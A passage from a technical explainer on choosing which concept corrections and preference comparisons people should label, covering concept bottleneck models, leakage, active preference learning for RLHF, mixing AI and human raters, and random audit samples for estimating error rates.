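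The middle four rules rely on the model's own concept probabilities. If the model gave B a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.9, the expected-change score for B would fall from 0.13 to about 0.002, whether or not B was present. So a confident mistake about an important concept can be ranked low on the list.

### How well the rules worked

In Shin and colleagues' tests on the bird dataset, which has 112 concepts, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 in order of concept uncertainty. On images of skin disease, ordering by expected change worked best, though its advantage over random order was smaller. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on birds but only to around 29% on skin images.

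The bird results are probably too optimistic. Researchers usually give every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Telling the model that a tern with white underparts has black ones leads it to the right species, while entering what the photograph shows can lead it to the wrong one. Some of the gain therefore comes from information that a person looking at the photograph would not have.

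Shin and colleagues also tested correcting concepts in groups, since the answer to a question such as "What colour is the wing?" can settle several concepts at once. Halving the error required correcting 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random, and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty. Corrections within a group tended to overlap, so they generally helped less than the same number of corrections spread across groups. Grouping can still save time if the reviewer can fill in a whole group after one look.

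The researchers also pooled the corrections for a whole batch of photographs and used them on the highest-scoring concepts, instead of allowing the same number for each photograph. This moved corrections from easy photographs to hard ones, which reduced the error further for every rule except the contribution rule.

The better rules need more computation. With k concepts, expected change and expected fall in uncertainty each run the second part of the model 2k + 2 times, or 226 times for the bird dataset. Contribution needs the equivalent of three runs, and uncertainty needs one. The extra computation rarely matters, because the second part is usually small and an expert's time is expensive. In simulations, random order became competitive only when a correction took very little time compared with running the model.

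Corrections can also do harm. Photographs of birds often don't show every feature, and a common practice was to record the hidden ones as absent. Shin and colleagues applied corrections that followed this practice to photographs for which the model had every concept right, and the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting level. A reviewer who can't see a wing should leave the model's estimate alone instead of entering "no".

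### Adding costs and learning whom to ask about what

Some concepts take more expertise to check than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a score that takes this into account:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

They first calibrated the concept probabilities, which reduces the problem of confident mistakes. They then rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1 and tuned the three weights on separate data.

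Influence is the difference between the current answer's probability and the average probability it would have after a correction. Averaging first lets increases and decreases partly cancel. In the example above, correcting B would raise the probability of "yes" by 0.05 or lower it by 0.72, but B's influence is only 0.03. If the second part of the model were exactly linear, every concept would have an influence of zero. Expected change avoids this problem because it measures the size of each change before averaging.

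One test used 13 findings to judge whether a chest X-ray was normal. After consulting experts, the researchers scored the effort of labeling each finding as 1 if almost anyone could label it, such as a fracture, 3 if it was moderately difficult and 10 if it was among the hardest. For the same total effort, the policy that considered these scores did better than the version that ignored them, and both did better than asking in a fixed or random order. With five questions, the method improved results by 5% to 10% over competitive alternatives across birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

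When the right answer is known, a policy can correct, at each step, the concept that most raises the probability of that answer. Chauhan and colleagues used this policy as an approximate upper limit, and it did noticeably better than their own method. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to imitate it. The right answers are available during training, so the model can learn to predict which concept the policy would choose next. The model also receives corrections during training, and the penalty for a wrong answer is heavier after several corrections than before any.

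Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that expected-change rules have a weakness, because a correction with a large expected effect will not necessarily move the answer towards the truth. Their training is meant to address this. Their model did about as well as earlier models when none received corrections, and significantly better when they all did.

### Putting the most useful concepts first

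A simpler approach is to fix one good order for all cases. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose each concept by

score = information about the answer − average information shared with the concepts already chosen

The second term prevents the list from starting with near-duplicates such as "red breast" and "red chest". The model then learns to answer from the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on up to the full set, so a reviewer can stop at any of these points.

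On the bird images, this model was 73.2% accurate without corrections. Accuracy rose to 88.7% after simulated reviewer corrections to the first 16 concepts, and to 98.5% after the first 32. With the part of the model trained on all 112 concepts instead, accuracy was only 83.0% and 91.9%. That part received a mixture of true values and predictions, which was absent from its training. These results again rely on labels shared by a whole species.

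The ordering helped much less on a harder dataset with 256 concepts, where accuracy did not start to recover until about 125 corrections. Random order took even more, but few organisations could make 125 corrections for one image.

Chen and colleagues also argue that their ordering makes the expected number of corrections grow only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. If each level of the list doubles the number of concepts, this requires the chance that a case needs a level to halve from one level to the next. On the bird images, the fitted rate was 0.9636 instead of 0.5. If this is a rate per level, the expected number of corrections would grow almost in proportion to the number of concepts.

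It can also be wasteful to check too many concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this with models that judge whether a Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are the rules that each row, column and block must contain every digit once. A model decides a board alone only if it can maintain 99% accuracy, and people check concepts on the rest. The researchers calculated

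work saved = share of boards the model decides − share of concepts that people check

On clear images, an ordinary concept bottleneck model saved 79.8% of the work without human checks and 81.9% when people checked up to three concepts on each deferred board. When they checked all 27 concepts, the model could decide more boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The work saved fell partly because the model often remained unsure about boards that broke only a few rules, even after people had verified every concept.

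### When a true correction makes the answer worse

The greatest threat to all these methods is leakage, where a concept's value carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose two bird species both have striped chests. The first part of a model could give one species a value of 0.91 for "striped chest" and the other 0.99. Both values mean "yes", but the second part can learn to tell the species apart by the difference between the values. When a person replaces either value with 1, that information is lost, and the model's answer may get worse even though the correction is accurate.

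*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to how these models are trained. Training rewards a variable for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. At the extreme, a variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the damage with computer-generated pictures of fictional robots. The models had to decide which of two types each robot belonged to. Because the researchers had written the rule that determined the type, they knew every concept's true value. They tested the same kind of model with several sets of concepts, using a version designed for automatic labelling in the last three cases:

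| Source of the concepts | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

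All the corrections were true, yet they lowered accuracy whenever software had chosen or labelled the concepts. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own value for each concept to yes or no. Rounding changed none of the model's judgments about the robot, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. So the models had been relying on information in the decimals, which any correction erases. They found the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

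An organisation can run this test before it asks anyone for corrections. If rounding the model's own concept values makes its answers much worse, accurate corrections may do the same.

The second row of the table shows a different limit, which is that no ordering rule can help with a concept missing from the list. An ordinary neural network without concepts was 88% accurate, which is more accurate than this model was even with every concept corrected. The list covered only six of the ten types of foot, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described. With all corrections made, the model was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

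The simplest remedy for leakage is to pass only yes or no to the second part of the model, but this makes the model less accurate before corrections. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty when a concept's value strays from its target, which is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Every bird with a striped chest should then get nearly the same value for that concept, which leaves little room for other information. The likely drawback is that the model can no longer make up for an incomplete list of concepts by encoding the missing information in the exact values.

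*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) penalises the total information that concepts carry about the input and rewards the information they carry about the answer. For one standard model on the bird images, this cut a score for leakage within individual concepts from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. With the penalty, each additional group of corrections improved the result, whereas without it accuracy dipped partway through the series. Some leakage remained, and it increased when the researchers removed half of the concepts, so a good list of concepts is still necessary even with a better penalty.

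### What people do when they can correct concepts

Most of these experiments assume that the person making a correction is always right. Skirzyński and colleagues relaxed this assumption by comparing a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. With the concepts from the true rule and the list that people would make, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, but the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

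A reviewer's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. The relevant measure is their accuracy on the concepts that the ordering rule will send them, which are likely to be the ones that are difficult for software.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections with 705 people. In the first study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 identified which of two sparrow species appeared in a photograph. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right on eight of the ten items.

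The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, to see only the model's answer, to see the concepts as well, or to see the concepts and be able to change them. When someone changed a concept, the model updated its answer.

| What participants had | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
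| Concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of AI support helped, with no significant difference between them. For birds, only the participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those who worked alone. Being able to change the concepts made almost no difference on average.

One reason is that about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. When the researchers left these people out, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for participants who saw only the model's answer. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept, compared with 79% of the other birds. Those who chose to make changes may have been more careful, although leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference for emails.

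People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones, but they missed most of the wrong ones. On birds, they changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of correct ones. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. If 20 of every 100 concepts were wrong, people correcting at the bird rates would fix about 7 and spoil 4 correct ones. At the email rates, they would fix about 4 and spoil 7, leaving the model with more wrong concepts than before. This may help explain why changing a concept did not improve accuracy on emails. Some of the spoiled concepts could also be matters of opinion, since people can reasonably disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

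Participants chose for themselves which concepts to check, so the study did not test an ordering rule. With only six concepts on the screen, they could look at all of them. A rule might help more with 112 concepts, where people would otherwise have to search for the few that matter. But it would mainly help them decide where to look, and they would still need to recognise a wrong value.

### Asking for a few human judgments

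The same choice arises when an AI system breaks a decision into several judgments and people have time to make only some of them. In a study of peer review, Tan and colleagues had AI models score papers on ten aspects and worked out which three to ask people about. Their answer is more exact than the ordering rules above because they derived it from the goal of predicting a paper's overall score with the smallest squared error.

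Let Y be the paper's average score from reviewers, A the AI's judgments on all ten aspects, and H the human judgment on one aspect. The first step is to predict H from A and call the remainder R. This is what the person can add to what the AI has already provided. In a linear model, the best prediction of the paper's score is then

prediction = average of Y + (weights × A) + b × R

where A is measured relative to its average, and b is how strongly the remainder predicts the score. R is uncorrelated with A, so the weights on A stay the same whichever aspect people judge. For the best prediction, the expected squared error is the variance of Y minus the variance of the prediction. The best aspect to ask about is therefore the one that adds the most variance to the prediction, which is

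gain = b² × Var(R)

The gain is the aspect's relevance multiplied by the variation that the AI leaves unexplained. If the AI always scores clarity exactly two points higher than people do, Var(R) is zero and asking about clarity gains nothing. If the AI gives every paper a similar score for novelty while people's scores vary, asking about novelty can help. With Var(R) = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.

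The remainders of different aspects may overlap, so the best three aspects to correct are not always the three with the highest individual gains. The full formula accounts for this by using the remainders' covariances. Ten aspects give only 120 possible sets of three, so a computer can easily check them all.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. These are the average errors in predicting a paper's score on a scale of 1 to 10, with GPT-5-mini as the AI and a linear model making the final prediction in all but the first row:

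| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own overall score | 1.87 |
| Its judgments on ten aspects | 0.70 |
| Human judgments on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| Its judgments, with human judgments on three chosen aspects | 0.475 |

The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A conference could therefore use these three as a fixed list and do equally well. More obvious ways of choosing did worse than the rule. Picking aspects by relevance alone did significantly worse than picking at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. When two aspects were picked, choosing those where the AI and people were likely to disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than the rule.

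The human judgments and the scores that the system had to predict came from the same existing reviews. A reviewer who disliked a paper would probably have criticised its evidence and given it a low score, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. To reduce this problem, the researchers took the judgments from one reviewer and predicted the average score given by the others. Adding human judgments of three aspects to the AI's judgments then provided 89% to 95% of the improvement from adding all ten, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test. The main result still holds, but the study can't show whether reviewers would give equally useful answers if asked about only three aspects. Asking about fewer aspects may not save them much time either, since they would still have to read the paper.

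The rule never chose ethics. Between 1.6% and 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the human judgments of ethics hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no weight. An ethical problem could still be the most important thing about a paper, and Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, even when the rule doesn't choose them. Reserving a question for ethics barely changed the prediction error.

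### Correcting the internal features of language models

Some language-model systems have internal variables that people can read. Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models, in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. Such a system is a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are the questions. The language model gives a probability for each possible answer, so the ordering rules apply unchanged. A question such as "Does this command delete files?" would go to a person first if the decision depended heavily on the answer and no answer had a high probability.

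Most of what a language model computes has no such labels. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the larger model's internal activity. When Koh and colleagues tested probes on ordinary image models, the probes had a 9% error rate on bird concepts, compared with 3% for concept bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not have shown how to correct one concept without changing others.

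To rank hidden features for human correction, a system would need to estimate how much each one affects the answer, which it can do by changing the feature and running the model again. It is harder to find a person who can tell what the feature's value should be. Anyone can check a photograph for a striped chest, but the input may not show what value a hidden feature should have. The feature may also carry other information, so overwriting it could do the same damage as leakage. Shin, Chauhan, Skirzyński and their colleagues all tested named concepts with known true values, so their results are not direct evidence that the same rules would work on hidden features.

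## Choosing the human labels that improve a model most

Correcting a concept improves only one answer, but also using the correction as training data can improve answers that nobody reviews. Active learning means choosing which cases people label based on how much the labels will improve the model's answers on other cases.

### Four selection rules

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain for labeling. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) traces the method to Lewis and Gale (1994). Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and selects the cases where their predictions differ most. Mutual information also compares several models, but it excludes uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Expected error reduction estimates how many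 mistakes a label would prevent on other cases.

Suppose the service in the running example wants to predict which answers its reviewers would approve. It has four equally plausible models and can get only one label. Answer A contains a joke, and all four models give it a 50% chance of approval because reviewers' tastes differ. Answer B uses a date format that no other answer uses. Two models give it a 95% chance and two give it 25%. Answer C applies a refund rule that 100 other answers also apply. Two models give all 101 answers a 90% chance and two give them 30%, and how a model rates these answers is unrelated to how it rates B.

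In the table, m is one model's probability, p is the average of the four, and H is entropy.

| Rule | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | H(p) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Query by committee | Variance of m | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | H(p) − average of H(m) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Expected error reduction | Expected errors on other cases now − expected errors after the label | 0 | 0 | 10 |

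Uncertainty sampling picks A, although its label would not improve the models. Query by committee and mutual information pick B, whose label would settle a real disagreement but affect no other answer. Only expected error reduction picks C.

The 10 in the last row comes from the 100 other answers about refunds. Their average probability of approval is 60%, so the service would predict approval for all of them, with 40 expected errors. If a reviewer approves C, the models that gave 90% become three times as credible as the others, the average rises to 75%, and the expected errors fall to 25. If the reviewer rejects C, the average falls to 37.5%, the service predicts rejection, and the expected errors fall to 37.5. Weighting these outcomes by their 60% and 40% chances gives 30 expected errors, 10 fewer than without the review.

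Expected error reduction applies the value of information to a model's future predictions. Computing it usually requires retraining the model for every possible label of every candidate, or 20,000 training runs for 10,000 candidates with two possible labels each. Most systems therefore use the rules that need less computation, as ActPRM did when choosing solutions for step labelling.

Query by committee and mutual information can also give different results, because some committee rules count votes instead of measuring variance. If half of the models give an answer a probability of 51% and the other half give it 49%, the vote is evenly split, but finding out which half is right would barely help.

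### What makes a comparison informative

Much human labelling for language models consists of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

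Both methods usually assume that the chance that a person prefers the first response depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, r₁ and r₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this chance is p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If each reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as accuracy and warmth, then p = σ(θ·z), where θ is the list of weights and z is the first response's features minus the second's. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning the reward is then a logistic regression on these feature differences.

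This makes it possible to calculate how much a comparison teaches. Let y be 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. The slope is how hard the label pushes on the weights. If the weights are already right, the pushes average to zero, and their average square is

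information = p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

where zzᵀ is the table of products of the feature differences. The information is zero if the responses have the same features, because z is then zero. It is also close to zero if almost everyone would prefer the same response, because p is then close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.5, the first factor is 0.25. At p = 0.95, it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

These two conditions are hard to meet together because responses with very different features tend to have a clear winner. With a single feature and pairs available at every size of difference, a label is most informative when the better response wins about 92% of the time. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose pairs close to 50%, many of which differ too little to teach the model much.

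With several features, the best comparison also depends on what earlier labels have covered. Let M be the sum of the information from all the labels so far. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the current estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of M grows. D-optimal design chooses comparisons to make this determinant as large as possible. A new label multiplies it by 1 + p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, so the rule is to pick the pair with the highest

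score = p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z

The second factor is large for differences that earlier comparisons have hardly tested. Suppose past labels give 10 units of information about accuracy, 1 about warmth and none about their combination. A pair that differs by 1 in accuracy, with an even chance of either response winning, scores 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025. An equally uncertain pair that differs by 1 in warmth scores 0.25 × 1/1 = 0.25. After a person labels the second pair, the information about warmth rises to 1.25 and the next such pair scores only 0.20, so the rule gradually shifts to pairs that differ in other features.

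*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a version without the factor p(1 − p), so software can update the matrix and its inverse with little computation after each comparison. The method selects comparisons in batches so that several people can label them in parallel.

### A guarantee that adapts to the difficulty of the problem

D-optimal design aims to estimate all the weights well, which may be more than the task requires. To pick the better response in a pair, a reward model only has to get the sign of θ·z right. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) bases its method on this observation. Suppose that after some labels, θ·z could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 for pair 1 and from −0.2 to 0.4 for pair 2. The range for pair 1 is more than three times as wide, but all of it is above zero,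 so the winner is already clear. Pair 2 needs more labels because its range includes zero.

Their measure of a problem's difficulty is

difficulty = minimum over λ of the maximum over pairs of zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z / (θ·z)²

Here λ is the share of labels that each pair receives, and M(λ) is the resulting information per label. The numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator measures how clear its winner is. Zhao and Jun's guarantee requires fewer labels when most pairs have clear winners, unlike earlier guarantees, which covered the worst case for a given number of features.

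The calculation requires the true weights, which are unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It begins with a warm-up set that covers all the features. In each round it sets aside the pairs whose estimated θ·z is far enough from zero, chooses new labels to resolve the rest, and halves the distance it requires. At the end it collects fresh labels for every comparison made in these rounds, because the proof holds only if the final estimate uses labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers. The final model picks the right winner in every pair with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ.

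Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any equally reliable method needs. The gap between their difficulty measure and this limit depends on how one-sided people's preferences are. If no response wins more than 90% of the time, the measure is at most 1.4 times the corresponding quantity in the lower limit. If some responses win 99% of the time, it can be up to 12.6 times as large. The full guarantee also includes constants, logarithmic factors and the labels used in the warm-up.

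A simpler greedy version always labels the pair with the highest

score = half the width of the plausible range − size of the estimated θ·z

Pair 1 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and pair 2 scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Now suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a θ·z of 1 and one with a θ·z of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels, while a rule that always labels the pair with the widest range needs about 10,000 because it keeps labeling pairs with clear winners.

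Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on stored human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward model on features from a frozen language model, added 50 labels at a time, and averaged 50 runs. The greedy rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. In a second test, where reward models picked the best of eight responses, the greedy rule again did better than the alternatives, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

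### Tests on language models and in simulation

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran a much larger test, with labels from an AI rater instead of people. Thirty open models answered each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of the answers. The AI rater scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average won. The researchers used the comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each score rose above the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

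| How the rule chose two answers | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
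| Always a large model against a small one, with no labels (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full original dataset.

Picking the most uncertain comparison trained the language model less well than picking at random. Melikidze and colleagues' explanation is that two answers of similar quality give a noisy training signal, while a good answer paired with a much worse one gives a clear signal. The theory above measures what a label reveals about people's preferences, but a comparison with a predictable result can still be good training material.

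DeltaQwen's results make the one-sixth figure harder to interpret. DeltaQwen used no labels and assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters always gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, yet it produced the best average for the language model. Much of the gain from DRTS and DeltaUCB may therefore come from pairing strong answers with weak ones rather than from labeling the most informative pairs. Labels seem to matter more for the reward model, where DeltaQwen did much worse than random selection.

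Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested Swiss InfoGain entirely in simulation. They gave 100 imaginary items hidden values and used a formula to decide each comparison, with some randomness and some ties. Swiss InfoGain runs a tournament in rounds and gives priority to pairs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to give more accurate values. The paper describes this as 86% greater data efficiency.

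One hundred items make only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair about 3.5 times on average. Ranking these 100 items is also easier than training a reward model, which has to score items it hasn't seen. An organisation can prepare random pairs in advance, but it can choose each round of a tournament only after people have finished the previous one.

### Dividing the labels between people and AI raters

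AI raters can label far more comparisons than people can, so another way to save human time is to have people label only the comparisons that the AI raters probably get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a language model label every comparison, then train a reward model on those labels. For each comparison, they subtract the reward model's score for the losing response from its score for the winner. They keep labels with a large positive gap because these fit the general pattern, and reverse labels with a strongly negative gap because these contradict it. People label only the doubtful cases in between, and the cycle repeats with the improved labels.

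On two datasets with existing human labels, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. However, a reward model trained on the AI's labels can also learn the AI's consistent mistakes. If the AI always prefers longer answers, a wrong label that favours a long answer may show a large positive gap. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels with large gaps, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so it would reveal only a major misunderstanding.

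*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels both to find a reward model's mistakes and to guide the language models that label similar cases. People carefully verify a set of comparisons, and the reward model then predicts the winner of each one. For every wrong prediction, software finds up to eight similar unlabelled comparisons. For a correct one, it finds fewer as the model's confidence rises, for example four at 60% and one at 90%. Language models then label these new comparisons, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons, and an automatic stage expanded the training set to 26 million. The largest resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks.

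A second opinion from stronger models can also expose confident mistakes. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) score each comparison by

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

where p is the AI rater's probability that the first response wins and μ is the average probability from three stronger models. If both are 0.5, the score is 0.25. If the rater gives 0.9 and the stronger models give 0.2, it is 0.65. Uncertainty sampling would put the 50% case first.

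The test used AI-generated preferences for imaginary people, so its "human" labels were stored answers that the researchers revealed when a rule asked for them. Each rule could replace 20% of the AI rater's labels. These are the averages over four datasets, where 100 would mean that every label was right and fully confident:

| How the rule chose the 20% | Quality of all the labels |
|---|---|
| No labels replaced | 81.6 |
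| Active preference learning | 82.6 |
| Random | 85.3 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 86.5 |
| Disagreement among the stronger models | 87.1 |
| Expected error | 90.1 |
| Best possible choice | 96.6 |

In this test, active preference learning, an existing method, selected the comparisons with the most certain outcomes. The AI rater had probably labelled most of these correctly, so replacing its labels with human labels achieved little.

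Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the mixed labels, using a version of their rule that gave extra weight to a chosen group of people and to those the labels represented badly. This rule achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from replacing every label, compared with 40% to 49% for uncertainty sampling with the same weights. In a small check, 13 people ranked responses from four models. On average, they ranked the model with 20% selected labels about level with the one trained on all the true labels, but they ranked the fully labelled model first more often (38% versus 27%).

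The extra weights determine whose preferences the model learns. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, without protecting the people the labels represented worst, that tenth received over a third of the budget. The quality of their labels rose by 9 to 10 points, but the overall average fell.

The method depends on a signal that separates the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that sending some questions to people and others to models achieved little of the possible gain on average. In tasks involving deception, routing by the model's consistency and routing by the question's content missed many of the same cases where people could have corrected the model.

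### How selection fails

Reviewers may end up labeling unusual cases that do little to improve the model. A garbled prompt, for example, may make the model very uncertain, as the rare date format did in the example, but resemble nothing that users normally ask. One remedy is to multiply a case's score by its average similarity to the other cases. However, this also lowers the scores of rare cases that can be dangerous.

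Questions without a right answer are harder to avoid. Zhao and Jun assume that one response in every pair is at least slightly better. If θ·z for the closest pair in the example above were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the greedy rule would need about 10,000 labels for that pair alone. If people were evenly split, it might never finish. An organisation can let reviewers answer "no preference" and stop asking about a pair after a set number of split votes. Choosing pairs by mutual information also helps, provided that the models have learned that people disagree.

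Selected cases can also resemble each other. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, 60 pairs were easy and 40 were hard, and all the hard pairs differed in the same hidden feature. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs, which provided little information about the other features. It settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. Rules that update their scores as they fill a batch, such as D-optimal design, reduce this repetition.

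Early in training, a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what to label because the model has hardly learned anything. This may be why uncertainty sampling started slowly on Anthropic's data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that the original work on learning from human preferences chose comparisons by disagreement among several reward models, and that this made results worse on some tasks. The usual remedy is to start with random or evenly spread labels. Cercola and colleagues also mix uncertain comparisons with comparisons between strong candidates. In a simulated optimisation problem, an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons.

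Labels chosen for one training method may work badly with another. DeltaQwen's data worked well with DPO but much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives that also learn from comparisons. Random data did comparatively well with both alternatives, but only in large amounts. DRTS and DeltaUCB were among the best with all three training methods. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety of models whose answers DRTS and DeltaUCB use. An organisation that expects to reuse its labels for years therefore has a reason to collect some of them at random.

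Choosing which comparisons to label sometimes works no better than picking them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning on models with up to 7 billion parameters, which kept training on comparisons between their own latest responses. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Selection gave no consistent improvement over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The extra computing time might be acceptable if it saved hours of an expert's work, but the test found no reliable reduction in the number of labels needed.

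Active selection did protect the general abilities of one weak model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained to be harmless. With random selection, the model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 10 and 12 points for two of the AI raters, with large differences between runs. With active selection, the score barely changed. Stronger models benefited much less.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which did worse than random in Ding and colleagues' comparison, so their result is little evidence about other methods. The pool of responses may also matter. Melikidze and colleagues chose between answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose between several answers from one model, where even a random pair was likely to be relevant to its current behaviour. A team can test whether selection helps on its own data by training one model on selected labels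 and another on the same number of random ones, then comparing the models on a separate random sample.

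## Random checks and the measurement of error rates

A service also needs a random sample to find out how many wrong answers reach its users. In the running example, reviewers read the 100 answers that the ranking puts first, and 30 of them are wrong, although the true error rate across all 1,000 answers is 5%. Because the reviewers don't read the other 900, their records would be the same whether 20 or 200 of those were wrong.

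The error rate that reviewers see can also mislead when tracked over time. If the ranking got worse and put only 15 wrong answers in the top 100, that rate would halve, but the wrong answers in the unread 900 would rise from 20 to 35.

### Sampling the unread answers

The remedy is a random reserve, which is the part of the review budget that goes to units drawn at random, whatever their priority score. Suppose the staff find time for 20 extra reviews a day, draw them at random from the 900, and notice every fault. In thirty days they check 600 answers and expect to find about 13 wrong ones, or 2.2%. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth through the luck of the draw, is

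√(rate × (1 − rate) / number of checks) = √(0.022 × 0.978 / 600) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3% to 3.7%.

To estimate the overall error rate, the staff add the errors they found in the top 100 to the estimate for the other 900. This gives 5%, with a standard error of 0.54 points. If they ignored the targeted reviews and drew 600 answers from the whole stream, the standard error would be 0.89 points, because luck would also affect how many high-risk answers entered the sample.

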